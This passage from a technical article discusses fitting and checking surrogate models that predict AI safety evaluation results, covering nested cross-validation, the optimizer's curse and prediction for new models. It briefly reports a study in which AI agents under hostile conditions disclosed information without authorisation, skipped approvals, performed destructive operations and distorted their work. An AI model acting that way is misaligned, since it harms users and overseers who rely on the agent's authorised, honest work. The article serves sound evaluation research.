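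The figure of 0.57 is a fair estimate if the evaluator will have run a tenth of the tasks on a new model, but far too optimistic if they will have run none. An evaluator with no results for the new model can still choose a validation set that resembles the real prediction problem. For example, holding out the largest model of another family would favour settings that work for models larger than those in the training data.

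### Nested cross-validation

Suppose the evaluator in the invented example uses cross-validation on the 96 configurations to compare 20 versions of the surrogate. The version with the lowest error will have won partly by luck, so its cross-validated error will be too low. *Nested cross-validation* corrects for this by repeating the choice inside each test:

1. Divide the 96 configurations into eight groups of 12 and set one group aside.
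2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the other 84 with all 20 versions, and choose the best.
3. Fit the chosen version to the 84 and predict the 12.
4. Repeat with each of the other groups set aside, then average the errors over all 96 configurations.

Nested cross-validation with eight outer groups, seven inner groups and 20 candidate versions of the surrogate takes 8 × 7 × 20 = 1,120 small fits and eight final ones, but no new queries. The eight outer rounds may choose different versions, so the result estimates the error of the whole procedure, including the choice, rather than that of one particular surrogate. Both loops should hold out the same kind of unit. If the surrogate has to predict new model families, both should hold out families.

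The 24 test configurations are still useful because nested cross-validation only accounts for choices made inside the loop. It does not account for an evaluator's decision to try a new kind of surrogate after seeing a disappointing result.

Ye and colleagues used nested cross-validation over model families to look for a small set of BIG-bench tasks from which a surrogate could predict a new family's results on all the other tasks. Six families give 6 × 5 = 30 ways to pick one family for choosing the tasks and another for the test. They scored each candidate set by its average R² over all 30. An eight-task set found by random search did as well as BIG-bench Hard, a widely used selection of 24 tasks.

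However, Ye and colleagues searched for the tasks in only one of the 30 arrangements, to save computing time. One of their search methods took about five days, so repeating it in every arrangement would have taken about five months. In 25 of the 30 arrangements, the search had already used the test family's full results, which could make the chosen sets look better than they are. Ye and colleagues note that a set tuned to one arrangement may also do worse in the others, which would have the opposite effect. Strict nesting would have avoided both problems by repeating the search in each arrangement.

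They took a similar shortcut in their main experiments, choosing the surrogate's settings on the first fold and reusing them in the other folds, where the first fold's validation records later served as test data. This probably had little effect on the random split, which had thousands of records in each fold, but it could matter with 96 configurations.

### Why actively chosen queries can't serve as a test set

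Because active selection produces an unrepresentative sample, the surrogate's error on the chosen queries can differ greatly from its error on the whole grid. Suppose 10% of the configurations are close to the safety limit, and the surrogate makes false-safe errors on 15% of those and 1% of the others. The rate over the whole grid is 2.4%. If active selection places half the queries near the limit, the rate among the queried configurations will be 8%.

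Cross-validation can also underestimate the surrogate's error. A rule that searches for the worst failures often selects several neighbouring configurations in the grid. When cross-validation leaves one of them out, the surrogate can predict it easily from the others, so the measured error will be lower than the error on configurations elsewhere.

Holding out some of the active queries at random doesn't solve this, because a random part of an unrepresentative sample is still unrepresentative. It also causes a subtler form of leakage, because each result influenced which configurations the rule queried next. Even a held-out result has therefore helped determine which other configurations are in the training data.

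The simplest solution is to draw the test set before active selection starts. In the invented example, the evaluator would query 24 random configurations, keep their results out of the selection rule, and use the rule to pick the other 96. If the rule meets LURE's conditions, the evaluator can instead use LURE to weight the errors, though a few dozen queries may be too few for a stable estimate.

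### Scoring only the items that the target has not run

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) splits its data by model, task and item. The researchers ran 65 language models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. In each of 20 random splits, they used 55 models as source models and ten as targets. The surrogate could use a target's results on some tasks but not on others. From each task with enough items, the researchers also held out 128 items for scoring and never gave the surrogate the target's results on them.

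This design tests separately whether the surrogate can predict more items from tasks the target has partly run and whether it can predict tasks the target hasn't run at all. On 112 tasks the target hadn't run, the best method's average error was below 7 percentage points after the target had run only 16 items from other tasks. Part of that error is sampling noise, which no surrogate could remove. If a model's true pass rate on a task is 80%, its measured rate on 128 items has a standard error of 3.5 points.

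Researchers often compare a prediction with the target's score on the whole benchmark, including the items the target has already run. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items and the target runs 50 of them. Half of the score is then known, so an error of 6 points on the other 50 items becomes an error of 3 points on the total. If the target runs all 100 items, the error is zero even if the surrogate is bad.

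Scoring only the unrun items removes this advantage. For a prediction q, a true pass rate θ and a measured pass rate s on u unrun items, the expected squared error is

E[(q − s)²] = E[(q − θ)²] + θ(1 − θ)/u

The last term is noise and is the same for every method, so any difference between two methods comes from how well they predict θ. When the target is the score on the whole benchmark, the formula has an extra term that depends on how many items the method ran and how closely its prediction follows their results. A method that runs more of a task's items can then look better without predicting the rest any better. The full score is still the right target for a developer who only wants the system's score on that benchmark.

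Krumdick and colleagues also took care not to use test results to tune their surrogate. It describes each model by a small number of abilities, and they chose three after analysing the training data. They kept three for the main results, even though later experiments on the target models showed that other numbers sometimes worked better.

The design's weak point is that it splits models and tasks at random. Of the 65 models, 17 are from Qwen, so every split has at least seven Qwen models among the source models. The 163 tasks come from only 27 datasets, and a random split can put one school subject from the MMLU exam among the tasks the target may run and another among the unseen tasks. The results therefore apply mainly to new models from familiar families and new tasks that resemble familiar ones.

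### Four levels of testing for simulated agents

When a surrogate replaces an AI agent in a running simulation, its predictions determine the situations it has to predict next. An ordinary test set can't show whether small errors will build up. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* deals with this by testing its surrogates at four levels. In the study, 17 language-model agents on a circle read a description of one another's positions, and each then moves forward, stays or moves back. A run of 100 steps takes 1,700 model calls. The surrogates predict the probabilities of the three moves without making those calls. The levels are as follows:

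1. **Repeatability.** The researchers measured the agents' responses to each arrangement of positions in two batches. They fit the surrogate to one batch and predict the other. The same arrangements appear in both, so a surrogate that only reproduced its training data could pass.
2. **New arrangements.** They hold out whole arrangements, with both measurements of each. They formed the held-out groups in four ways, such as leaving out one shape of arrangement at a time.
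3. **Coverage.** They check whether the arrangements that arise in running populations have close matches in the training data, and whether the agents responded consistently to those matches.
4. **New runs.** They freeze the surrogate, let it generate whole simulations, and compare these with new runs of the real agents.

A surrogate that failed one level did not go on to the next, which avoided new runs for surrogates that were unlikely to work.

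The researchers built three surrogates, one for each way of describing the positions to the agents. All three passed the test on new arrangements, but the two for histogram descriptions failed the coverage check. For one of these, none of the 36 arrangements checked had adequate support in the training data, and for the other, only 5% of 1,430 did. A check that measured only distance from the training data would have passed this last surrogate, because all 1,430 arrangements had an exact match there. It failed because responses to the most similar arrangements varied too much to support a reliable prediction.

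The third surrogate, for descriptions by summary statistics, also had a fault that the test on new arrangements had missed. On 30 arrangements from running populations, it gave the agents an average 13% chance of staying put, when they always moved. The researchers corrected this, froze the new version and compared it with the old one on 44 new runs, which took 55,600 model calls. The new version predicted the agents' moves better, but its average error in predicting their final alignment was only 0.013 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

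The researchers chose the type of surrogate using the repeatability test, which favours surrogates that reproduce results for arrangements already in the training data. The test on new arrangements would have been a better basis for the choice, because it is closer to what the surrogate has to do in a simulation.

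## Checking the surrogate before using it to choose a configuration

In the invented example, the evaluator has fitted the surrogate to 96 configurations and now opens the results for the 24 test configurations. These results show how large the surrogate's errors are on a typical configuration. But the developer wants to ship the configuration with the lowest predicted attack success rate, and that prediction is more likely than most to be too low.

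### What to report on the test set

The evaluator should report the root-mean-square error in percentage points, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the 24 predicted and measured rates. The simplest baseline for comparison predicts the training average for every configuration. Suppose the surrogate's error is 2.4 points. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points and the measurement noise is 1.3 points, the baseline's error is √(4² + 1.3²), or 4.2 points, so the surrogate has learned a good deal. If the true rates' standard deviation is only 2 points, the baseline's error is also 2.4 points and the surrogate adds nothing. A surrogate with interaction terms should also beat an additive model, which is a harder baseline.

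Rank correlation measures how well the surrogate orders the configurations. The training average gives no order, so a better baseline ranks them by the number of safeguards switched on. With only 24 configurations, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 0.9. For pass/fail results, the usual equivalent is the AUC, the chance that the surrogate ranks a random pass above a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5. In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, the surrogate had an AUC of 0.78 on new configurations but 0.55 on unseen tests.

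If the surrogate gives a margin of error, the evaluator should check how often measured results fall within it. The margin has to cover both the surrogate's uncertainty and the measurement noise. If these have standard deviations of 2.0 and 1.3 points, a 90% interval extends 3.9 points either side of the prediction. About 22 of the 24 results should fall inside their intervals, and six or more misses would occur less than 3% of the time if the stated uncertainty were correct. The evaluator should also check the width of the intervals, because wide intervals can contain 90% of results even if the surrogate predicts no better than the training average. When the true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, an interval of 6.9 points either side of that average does so.

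To measure false-safe errors at the 12% limit, the evaluator should report how many configurations the surrogate predicts will meet the limit and how many of those exceed it. The baseline is the share of all configurations that exceed the limit, which is the error rate from labeling every configuration safe. Measurement noise makes the error count less accurate. A configuration with a true rate of 11.5% will measure above 12% about a third of the time, so it is worth running more prompts on every test configuration just above or below the limit.

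A lower average error doesn't always mean fewer mistakes at a threshold. *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 models that predict whether a crystal is stable. One had an average error of 0.138 electronvolts per atom, worse than the 0.124 from always predicting the average. Yet 43.6% of the crystals it predicted to be stable were stable, compared with 15% of all the crystals. A variant with extra training data cut the error to 0.113, but the share fell to 39.2% because more of its predictions lay close to the threshold, where a small error changes the classification. Even for the most accurate model, with an error of 0.036, 23% of the crystals predicted to be stable were not.

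### Separating the surrogate's error from the noise

Part of the 2.4-point test error comes from the measurements. If the noise is independent of the surrogate's error, their squares add up, so the surrogate's own error is

√(2.4² − 1.3²) = √4.07 ≈ 2.0 points

This subtraction works for root-mean-square errors but not for average absolute errors. The estimate is also rough because there are only 24 test configurations. If the errors are approximately normal, the 95% interval for the surrogate's own error runs from about 1.3 to 3.1 points.

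The noise figure of 1.3 points may be too high. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates *prediction noise*, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, from *data noise*, which arises from the choice of questions. The formula √(p(1 − p)/m) includes both. If every configuration runs the same 500 prompts, and the surrogate only has to predict the rate on those prompts, the noise floor consists of prediction noise alone. If prediction noise makes up a third of the variance, the floor is about 0.8 points and the surrogate's own error is 2.3 points. Using the full 1.3 would understate the surrogate's error. Running a few configurations twice on the same prompts, as described earlier, measures the correct floor directly.

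### Why the lowest prediction is usually too low

A low prediction can come from a low true rate or from an underestimate, and the lowest of 1,024 predictions usually reflects both. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the best estimate is on average worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. If three options have the same true value and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate is on average 0.85 too optimistic. This bias shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than the original article reported. For options two standard deviations apart, Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) gives 0.21 instead of 0.05.

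*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies AI systems that repeatedly test changes to themselves and keep the one with the best result. Its formula for the average overstatement applies here too:

(1 − h²) × s × κ

Here s is the standard deviation of the predictions, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected highest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution. For K = 1,024, κ is about 3.25.

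Suppose the true rates in the invented example are normally distributed with an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 4 points, and the surrogate's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2 points. Then s is √(16 + 4), or 4.47 points, and h² is 16/20, or 0.8. The lowest prediction will be about 25 − 3.25 × 4.47, or 10.5%, which meets the 12% limit. On average, though, this prediction will be too low by 0.2 × 4.47 × 3.25, or 2.9 points. The true rate is about 13.4%, so shipping the configuration would be a false-safe error.

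Screening against a limit has a similar effect even with one candidate. Suppose a configuration has a true rate of 14%, and the surrogate's error is again unbiased with a standard deviation of 2 points. The prediction falls below the 12% limit 16% of the time, and those predictions are on average 3.1 points too low.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average, moving less reliable estimates further. In the example, the lowest prediction is 14.5 points below the average. Multiplying that distance by h² reduces it to 11.6 points, so the corrected prediction is 13.4%. Ridge regression and Gaussian processes already do some of this shrinking, so their lowest predictions may need less correction.

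The correction assumes that errors are equally large everywhere. In *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents search for better wing designs, the surrogate's errors vary most for designs far from its data, and the search leads to those designs. A developer who favours configurations with almost every safeguard on has the same problem, because a random sample contains very few such configurations.

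A surrogate with the wrong form can fail completely. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated, and the analysts use separate data to fit and evaluate it. The model still predicts its best result at the edge of the range, where the true result is zero. An additive surrogate that ignores the overlap between two filters could fail in the same way on a configuration that uses both.

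### An upper bound for 1,024 candidates

*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, a 2026 preprint by Shuangxiu Ma and Wenhe Zhao, gives a bound that doesn't depend on how the true rates vary. Ma and Zhao consider searches for the highest score, where the danger is an overestimate. With the signs reversed, their result says that the expected underestimate for the selected configuration is at most

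2σ√(ln N)

where N is the number of candidates and σ is the size of the surrogate's errors. With σ = 2 points and N = 1,024, this is 2 × 2 × √6.93, or about 10.5 points.

The bound holds if each configuration's error has mean zero and is *sub-Gaussian* with scale σ, which roughly means that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The errors can depend on one another in any way.

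The actual underestimate will usually be well below 10.5 points. Ma and Zhao's proof also contains a tighter bound, σ√(2 ln(N + 1)), which gives 7.4 points. If all 1,024 configurations had the same true rate and the errors were independent and normal, the average underestimate would be about 6.5 points, compared with 2.9 when the true rates vary as in the example above. Similar configurations also tend to have similar errors, so there are fewer independent chances of a very large error.

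However, an evaluator can't easily confirm the assumptions. The 2.0-point error is an average over random configurations, and some may have larger errors. If the surrogate consistently underestimates one kind of configuration, its errors there don't average zero, and the bound no longer applies. Even when the bound applies, it limits only the average underestimate over many searches, so the underestimate in a single search can be larger.

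### Average accuracy and the quality of the choice

A surrogate can have a very small average error and still lead to a bad choice. Suppose half of 1,024 configurations have an attack success rate of 10% and half have 30%. The surrogate predicts every rate exactly, except that it predicts 5% for one of the 30% configurations. Its root-mean-square error is 0.8 points and its R² is 0.994, but choosing the lowest predicted rate selects that configuration. A random test set of 24 configurations has only a 2.3% chance of including it.

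Ma and Zhao generalize this example. They prove that a surrogate's R² can be arbitrarily close to 1 even when its top-ranked candidate is the worst available. R² can also be far below zero when the top-ranked candidate is the best, because predictions on the wrong scale can still be in the right order. They also prove that the top-ranked candidate is within a tolerance ε of the best for every set of candidates if and only if the surrogate never reverses the order of two candidates whose true values differ by more than ε.

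They tested this on the design tasks mentioned earlier, for which they knew every true result. The tasks covered 1,152 settings for boosted trees on diabetes data, 576 settings for a support-vector classifier (an older type of machine learning model) on breast-cancer data, and 15,625 designs for image-recognition networks. None of the tasks is a safety evaluation.

Ma and Zhao fitted 432 surrogates of six kinds, each to between 40 and 400 results. They trained half of the surrogates on random candidates and the rest only on candidates from the worse half. Each surrogate repeatedly picked the candidate it predicted to be best out of 100 random ones, and they recorded how far its picks fell short of the true best. They then compared this shortfall with three statistics: R², the pair test and the champion test. The pair test measures how often the surrogate reverses the order of two random candidates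 whose true values differ by more than the tolerance. The champion test measures how often a new random candidate beats the surrogate's pick by more than the tolerance. The table gives the strength of each statistic's rank correlation with the shortfall.

| Task and training data | Champion test | Champion test, 120 rounds | Pair test | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, random | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
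| Boosted trees, worse half | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Support-vector classifier, random | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Support-vector classifier, worse half | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Image networks, random | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Image networks, worse half | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The champion test closely imitates the choice whose quality it predicts, so its high correlations are partly a result of its design, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge. The results for R² are more informative. R² predicted the quality of the choice fairly well on the first two tasks but poorly on the third, and an evaluator who saw only the R² couldn't have told how far to trust it.

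Surrogates of the same kind also differed in how often they picked overestimated candidates. On the support-vector task, two ridge regressions each overestimated about 25% of random candidates by more than the tolerance. When they picked from 1,000 candidates, one never picked an overestimated candidate and the other always did. Calibrating on random candidates did not prevent such picks either. Ma and Zhao gave 16 surrogates a safety margin that should fail 20% of the time. It failed on 12% to 23% of random candidates, but on up to 99% of one surrogate's picks.

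A surrogate fit may be dangerous if its prediction for the selected candidate is better than every measured result in the training data. Checking this requires no new evaluations. In an exploratory test on 60 ridge regressions, the check almost perfectly separated the dangerous fits from the harmless ones. It didn't work for boosted trees, although only seven of the 60 tree fits were dangerous.

### Only real evaluations may certify a result

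Ma and Zhao recommend using surrogates freely to propose candidates but never to certify them. All reported values, and all decisions to rule out a candidate or stop searching, should rest on real evaluations alone. They prove that, with valid confidence intervals, this procedure reaches correct conclusions with the stated probability however bad the surrogate is, although a bad surrogate wastes queries.

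They also show how a program without this rule can certify the wrong configuration. Suppose two configurations have true attack success rates of 5% and 30%, and the surrogate ranks them in the wrong order. If the program records each prediction as a new measurement, it will collect many identical "results" and its confidence intervals will narrow. It will eventually certify the 30% configuration without a single query. The proof doesn't rule out methods that use real results to correct for the surrogate's errors. A later section covers those methods.

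In an experiment on the boosted-tree task, a good surrogate cut the real evaluations needed to find a good setting from 204 to 94. A surrogate fitted only to poor settings did worse than random search for most of the budget, but the reported values were still sound because they came from real runs. When Ma and Zhao trusted this biased surrogate without checking, it predicted a score of 0.43 for the chosen setting, but the true score was 0.34.

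In the invented example, the developer should therefore run the selected configuration on 500 fresh prompts before shipping it. If at most 47 prompts (9.4%) succeed, the true rate is below 12% with 95% confidence, assuming the prompts are independent and represent the attacks that matter. If the developer tests five finalists and keeps the best, there is again some selection bias, though less than before. When the finalists are equally safe and the noise is 1.3 points, the lowest measured rate is about 1.5 points too low on average, so the winner needs another run on new prompts.

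### Auditing the surrogate's own choices

A developer who will use the surrogate for many choices can test how often its choices fail. Each round of the audit has three steps:

1. Draw a random pool of candidates, as large as the pools the developer will choose from.
2. Find the candidate with the lowest predicted attack success rate.
3. Run the real evaluation on that candidate and record whether it breaks the limit.

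As with the test configurations in the last section, if 59 independently drawn selections produce no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%. An audit that allows one failure needs 93 selections, and the evaluator has to choose between the two plans before starting.

Getting the same assurance by testing random candidates takes far more tests. If a share p of candidates are false-safe, a pool of N contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and in the worst case the surrogate picks a false-safe candidate whenever the pool contains one. With pools of 100, the evaluator would have to show that p is below about 0.05%, which means testing roughly 5,800 random candidates without finding a false-safe one.

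The audit doesn't help a developer who will choose only once from all 1,024 configurations. The surrogate would make the same choice in every round, and 59 runs of one configuration are evidence about that configuration only. The audit would suit a developer who sets up the invented system for many customers, each of whom can accept a different 100 or so configurations. The surrogate would often choose the same few configurations, so 59 rounds would involve only about 23 different ones. The evaluator could query each one once and reuse its result, although the 5% limit would then apply to the measured results, including their noise.

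A surrogate needs a new audit if it is refitted or if the pools or the evaluation change. Ma and Zhao tested re-auditing with surrogates that they had fitted and audited on one image dataset and then used to pick network designs for two others. Each audit set a minimum value that picks should fall below at most 20% of the time. All 24 repeat audits, at 120 queries each, produced a minimum that met this limit.

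When a surrogate fails an audit, the best repair is to run real evaluations on the candidates with the best predictions and replace those predictions with the results. In Ma and Zhao's simulations, 50 to 530 of these corrections were enough, while correcting 6,400 random candidates was never enough.

Showing that the selected candidate is close to the best in its pool takes many more queries. With pools of 100 and a permitted failure rate of 10%, their champion test needs at least 5,990 queries, and they prove that no other audit can do much better in the worst case. A developer with a fixed safety limit usually doesn't need this stronger claim.

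*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a similar check for real AI models. Before release, the developer has the new model respond to samples from recent conversations with an earlier model, and uses the responses to estimate how often the new model will misbehave. After release, the developer repeats the measurements on the new model's own conversations. This tests the forecasts under the conditions they were meant for, but only after users have the model.

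### When a surrogate reduces the cost of a certified result

Whether a surrogate saves real evaluations depends on what the developer wants to certify. Ma and Zhao prove that it can't reduce the number of real evaluations needed to certify the best candidate on a fixed list if a result for one candidate gives no information about the others, because every candidate then needs at least one. That number can be very large when the results are noisy and several candidates have similar scores. On the boosted-tree task, certifying that a setting's score was below the best by at most 5% of the score range took an average of 480,555 noisy evaluations, compared with 340 for recommending a setting without a certificate.

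The proof doesn't fully apply to the invented system because its configurations share the same ten components, so a result for one carries information about others. Ma and Zhao leave open how much a surrogate can save in such cases.

Surrogates can greatly reduce the number of real evaluations needed when any sufficiently good candidate will do and new candidates are trivial to generate. Ma and Zhao counted a candidate as good enough if it was in the top 1%, which random search finds once in 100 evaluations on average. When a surrogate picked from pools of 100 and each pick got a real evaluation, the number of evaluations per success fell by a factor of 25 for the image networks and 33 for the boosted trees. These factors exclude the evaluations used to fit and audit the surrogate. With 200 training results and 120 audit queries included, the reduction for the image networks was a factor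 of 6 for 25 certified designs and 14 for 100, and the surrogate broke even at about four designs. A smarter search that used only real evaluations would narrow the gap.

A developer can use the same calculation to decide whether to fit a surrogate at all. If one in ten configurations in the invented example met the 12% limit, random testing would find one after about ten queries on average, so using 96 queries on a surrogate to find a single safe configuration would be wasteful. A surrogate helps more when safe configurations are rare, or when the developer wants to compare many of them to find the most useful one.

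## Prediction for new models and new benchmarks

Prediction is most useful for a new AI model that nobody has fully tested. The source models are then all older and often weaker. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested how well eleven prediction methods work in this situation. Ridge regression on random items, the simple recipe described earlier, was among the best methods when the target models resembled the source models but among the worst when the targets were stronger.

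### Eleven methods on similar and stronger models

Zhang and colleagues collected full results for 83 to 448 models on each of 19 benchmarks, which have between 277 and 50,000 items. Each method could use a target model's results on 50 items and had to estimate its score on the whole benchmark. In one test, a random 75% of the models were source models and the rest were targets. In the other, the source models were the weakest half and the targets were the top 30%, which imitates the release of better models. The table gives the average error in percentage points over 100 repetitions.

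| Method | Random split | Stronger targets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample (pass rate on 50 items) | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Ridge regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| The same, with the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Lasso | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Joint optimisation of items and weights | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
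| Anchor Points, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Item response theory with Anchor Points | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Bias-corrected random sample | 3.3 | 4.0 |

With random splits, ridge regression had an error of 2.9 points, compared with 4.8 for the plain sample. The choice of items mattered little, since searching through 10,000 random sets only lowered the error to 2.7. With stronger targets, the regression's error was 13.6 points, about three times that of the plain sample. Increasing the number of items to 200 per target only lowered the regression's error to 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain sample.

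Only the bias-corrected method was more accurate than the plain sample on stronger targets. It starts from the pass rate on the random items and adjusts it with predictions based on the source models (a later section gives the formula). It had lower error on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but the average reduction in error was only 13% with 50 items and 2% with 200.

Zhang and colleagues also report that a plain sample of twice the size beat every method, even with random splits, but their averages don't fully support this. A plain sample of 100 items had an error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.9 for ridge regression on 50. A plain sample of 200 items and the best method on 100 were about equal, at 2.1 and 2.0 points. The claim holds for stronger targets, where 100 plain items gave an error of 3.1 points and no method did better than 4.0 with 50. Doubling the sample is therefore a good alternative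 to a surrogate when items are cheap to run, and it needs no source models.

### How a new model breaks the old patterns

The regression learns which items the source models tend to pass or fail together. Suppose a benchmark has 500 easy items and 500 hard ones, and the source models pass between 20% and 90% of the easy items and none of the hard ones. For these models, the total score is always half the pass rate on the easy items, and the regression learns this rule. It gives the hard items a weight of zero, because an item that every source model fails can't explain differences between the models' scores.

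A new model passes 90% of the easy items and 80% of the hard ones. Its true score is 85%, but the regression predicts about 45%. The pass rate on a simple random sample of 50 items would be right on average, with a standard error of 5 points. Testing the new model on more items doesn't improve the regression's prediction, because passing hard items doesn't raise it.

Real benchmarks show the same effect to a lesser degree. On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, Zhang and colleagues restricted the source models to those with less than 80% accuracy. The regression still beat the plain sample for targets similar to the source models, but its predictions got much worse for targets above 80%. Item response theory generally held up better on stronger targets, probably because passing a hard item raises a model's estimated ability and therefore its predicted chance of passing every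 other item.

### Measuring model similarity

Two models can have the same score and fail on completely different items. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure similarity by how often two models agree beyond what their scores alone would produce. For a target with pass rate p and a source model with pass rate p′, the agreement expected by chance is

c_exp = pp′ + (1 − p)(1 − p′)

and the similarity is

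(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of items that both models pass or both fail. If the pass rates are 80% and 70%, chance agreement is 62%. If the models in fact agree on 81% of items, their similarity is 0.19/0.38, or 0.5. Averaging this over all the source models gives the target's similarity to the whole group.

They then compared similarity with prediction error. A score p near 0% or 100% is easier to estimate from a sample, so they first divided each error by √(p(1 − p)). For almost every method except the plain sample, less similar targets tended to have larger errors. The relationship was modest. For ridge regression, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. Low similarity is therefore a sign that the error may be larger, but it isn't enough to predict the size of the error for a particular model.

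The bias-corrected method also depends on similarity, because its adjustment helps only if the source models' results predict the target's. On ImageNet, it had a lower average error with 50 items than the plain sample had with 100, but a higher error for the least similar models.

### What may differ for safety benchmarks

The 19 benchmarks test subjects such as mathematics, law, medicine and image recognition, where newer models usually score higher. None of them measures safety. A more capable model doesn't necessarily refuse more harmful requests, so its safety score may well fall within the range of the older models, which would remove one source of error. However, developers change safety training, and a new model might refuse malware requests as reliably as its predecessors while complying with fraud requests that they refused. The relationships between items would then change even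 though the total score was similar to those of older models.

Zhang and colleagues' targets all scored higher than the source models, and the regression in the example above underrated the new model. In safety evaluation, overrating a target that is less safe than every source model is a greater concern. Suppose the source models refuse all of 500 harmful requests and differ only on another 500, so the regression gives the first 500 a weight of zero. If a new model refuses 90% of the second group but only 60% of the first, the regression predicts a refusal rate of 95%, while the true rate is 75%.

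Removing items on which every source model got the same result, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did before fitting, has a similar effect. It makes sense for comparing existing models, since those items don't separate them. But the removed items may reveal a new kind of unsafe model, so a short test for new models should include a random sample of them.

### Reusing a surrogate when the AI model changes

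A developer who replaces the AI model in the invented system would like to keep the surrogate for its 1,024 configurations instead of running another 120 queries. Reusing the surrogate works only if the safeguards have similar effects on both models.

*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence, although its 16 configurations vary an agent's working conditions rather than its safeguards. The simulated user can be supportive or press the agent to skip approvals. Other agents can warn against shortcuts or encourage them, and the agent's memory can contain cautious or resentful notes. Luo and colleagues ran six models from six developers on 210 tasks in each configuration, and AI judges recorded three kinds of unsafe outcome.

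Across all pairs of models, the median rank correlation over the 16 configurations was 0.874 for unauthorised disclosure of information, 0.700 for destructive operations and 0.715 for poor or distorted work. Correlations this high make a ranking from an earlier model useful for deciding which configurations to query first on a new one. They probably overstate how well a ranking would separate similar configurations, because the conditions ranged from protective to openly hostile.

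Which of two configurations is safer can depend on the model. With a hostile user and nothing else changed, GPT-5.2 produced at least one unsafe outcome in 74.8% of runs, and HY-3, a Tencent model, did so in 21.4%. With a supportive user and a hostile memory, the rates were 58.6% and 30.5%. The second configuration was safer for GPT-5.2 but less safe for HY-3. Each rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

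Absolute rates carry over much less well than rankings. Suppose an evaluator measures GPT-5.2 only under neutral conditions, where its unsafe rate is 30.0%, and uses HY-3 to estimate the effect of a hostile user, which raises HY-3's rate from 12.9% to 21.4%. Adding HY-3's change in log-odds to GPT-5.2's baseline gives a prediction of 44%, which is 31 points too low.

The effect of protective measures also varied by model. Adding protective colleagues to the hostile-user configuration lowered the average unsafe rate by 5.8 points, but only three of the six models improved. Some interactions were more consistent. In five of the six models, each kind of unsafe outcome was less common with three hostile influences than with two. All six models come from roughly the same period, so the study doesn't show whether a ranking holds across model generations.

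### Benchmarks with few results or none

A target's other scores can be used to predict its score on a benchmark it hasn't run, but the accuracy depends on the benchmark. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) tested this on AI agents by hiding a random half of each agent's scores on 54 benchmark metrics. The typical error was 6.3 percentage points, but it was 20.2 on FinanceAgent and 22.1 on ResearchCodeBench, which measure abilities that the other benchmarks cover poorly. A benchmark for a new safety risk would probably also be hard to predict, since people usually build such benchmarks to measure something that existing tests miss.

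If no model has been tested on the benchmark, the surrogate can use only the text of its items. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, address this by using a language model to rate what each item demands on 18 scales. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the item is. For each AI model, they train a predictor on that model's results on rated items to learn which demands the model can meet. A model whose ability on one scale is 2 will probably fail an item that demands 4 on that scale. The predictor can be applied to any new item once a language model has rated it.

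In a test on 15 models and 63 tasks, the demand-based predictor beat predictors that used numerical representations of the text or a fine-tuned language model. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks withheld from the fit, but its accuracy may still drop on a new benchmark, because the other predictors may just have lost more accuracy. The method needs the target model's own results on a set of rated items, so it helps more with new benchmarks than with untested models.

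The 18 scales are also harder to apply to safety because they describe the abilities a task requires. A request for a phishing email requires little ability, but a very capable model may still refuse it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding scales for tendencies that affect safety. Without them, the predictor would suit tests of dangerous capabilities better than tests of refusal.

Research on conventional classifiers, mostly for images, shows how the choice of test can make such predictions look better than they are. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten ways of predicting a trained classifier's accuracy on new data without labels, using 1,444 classifiers and 29 datasets. Most methods ranked accuracy well on artificially corrupted versions of familiar images, the kind of data earlier studies had mostly used. They generally failed on natural changes, such as photographs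 from different camera locations. Testing a surrogate for attack prompts only on reworded versions of known attacks could hide the same weakness.

### Better coverage, closer references and more of them

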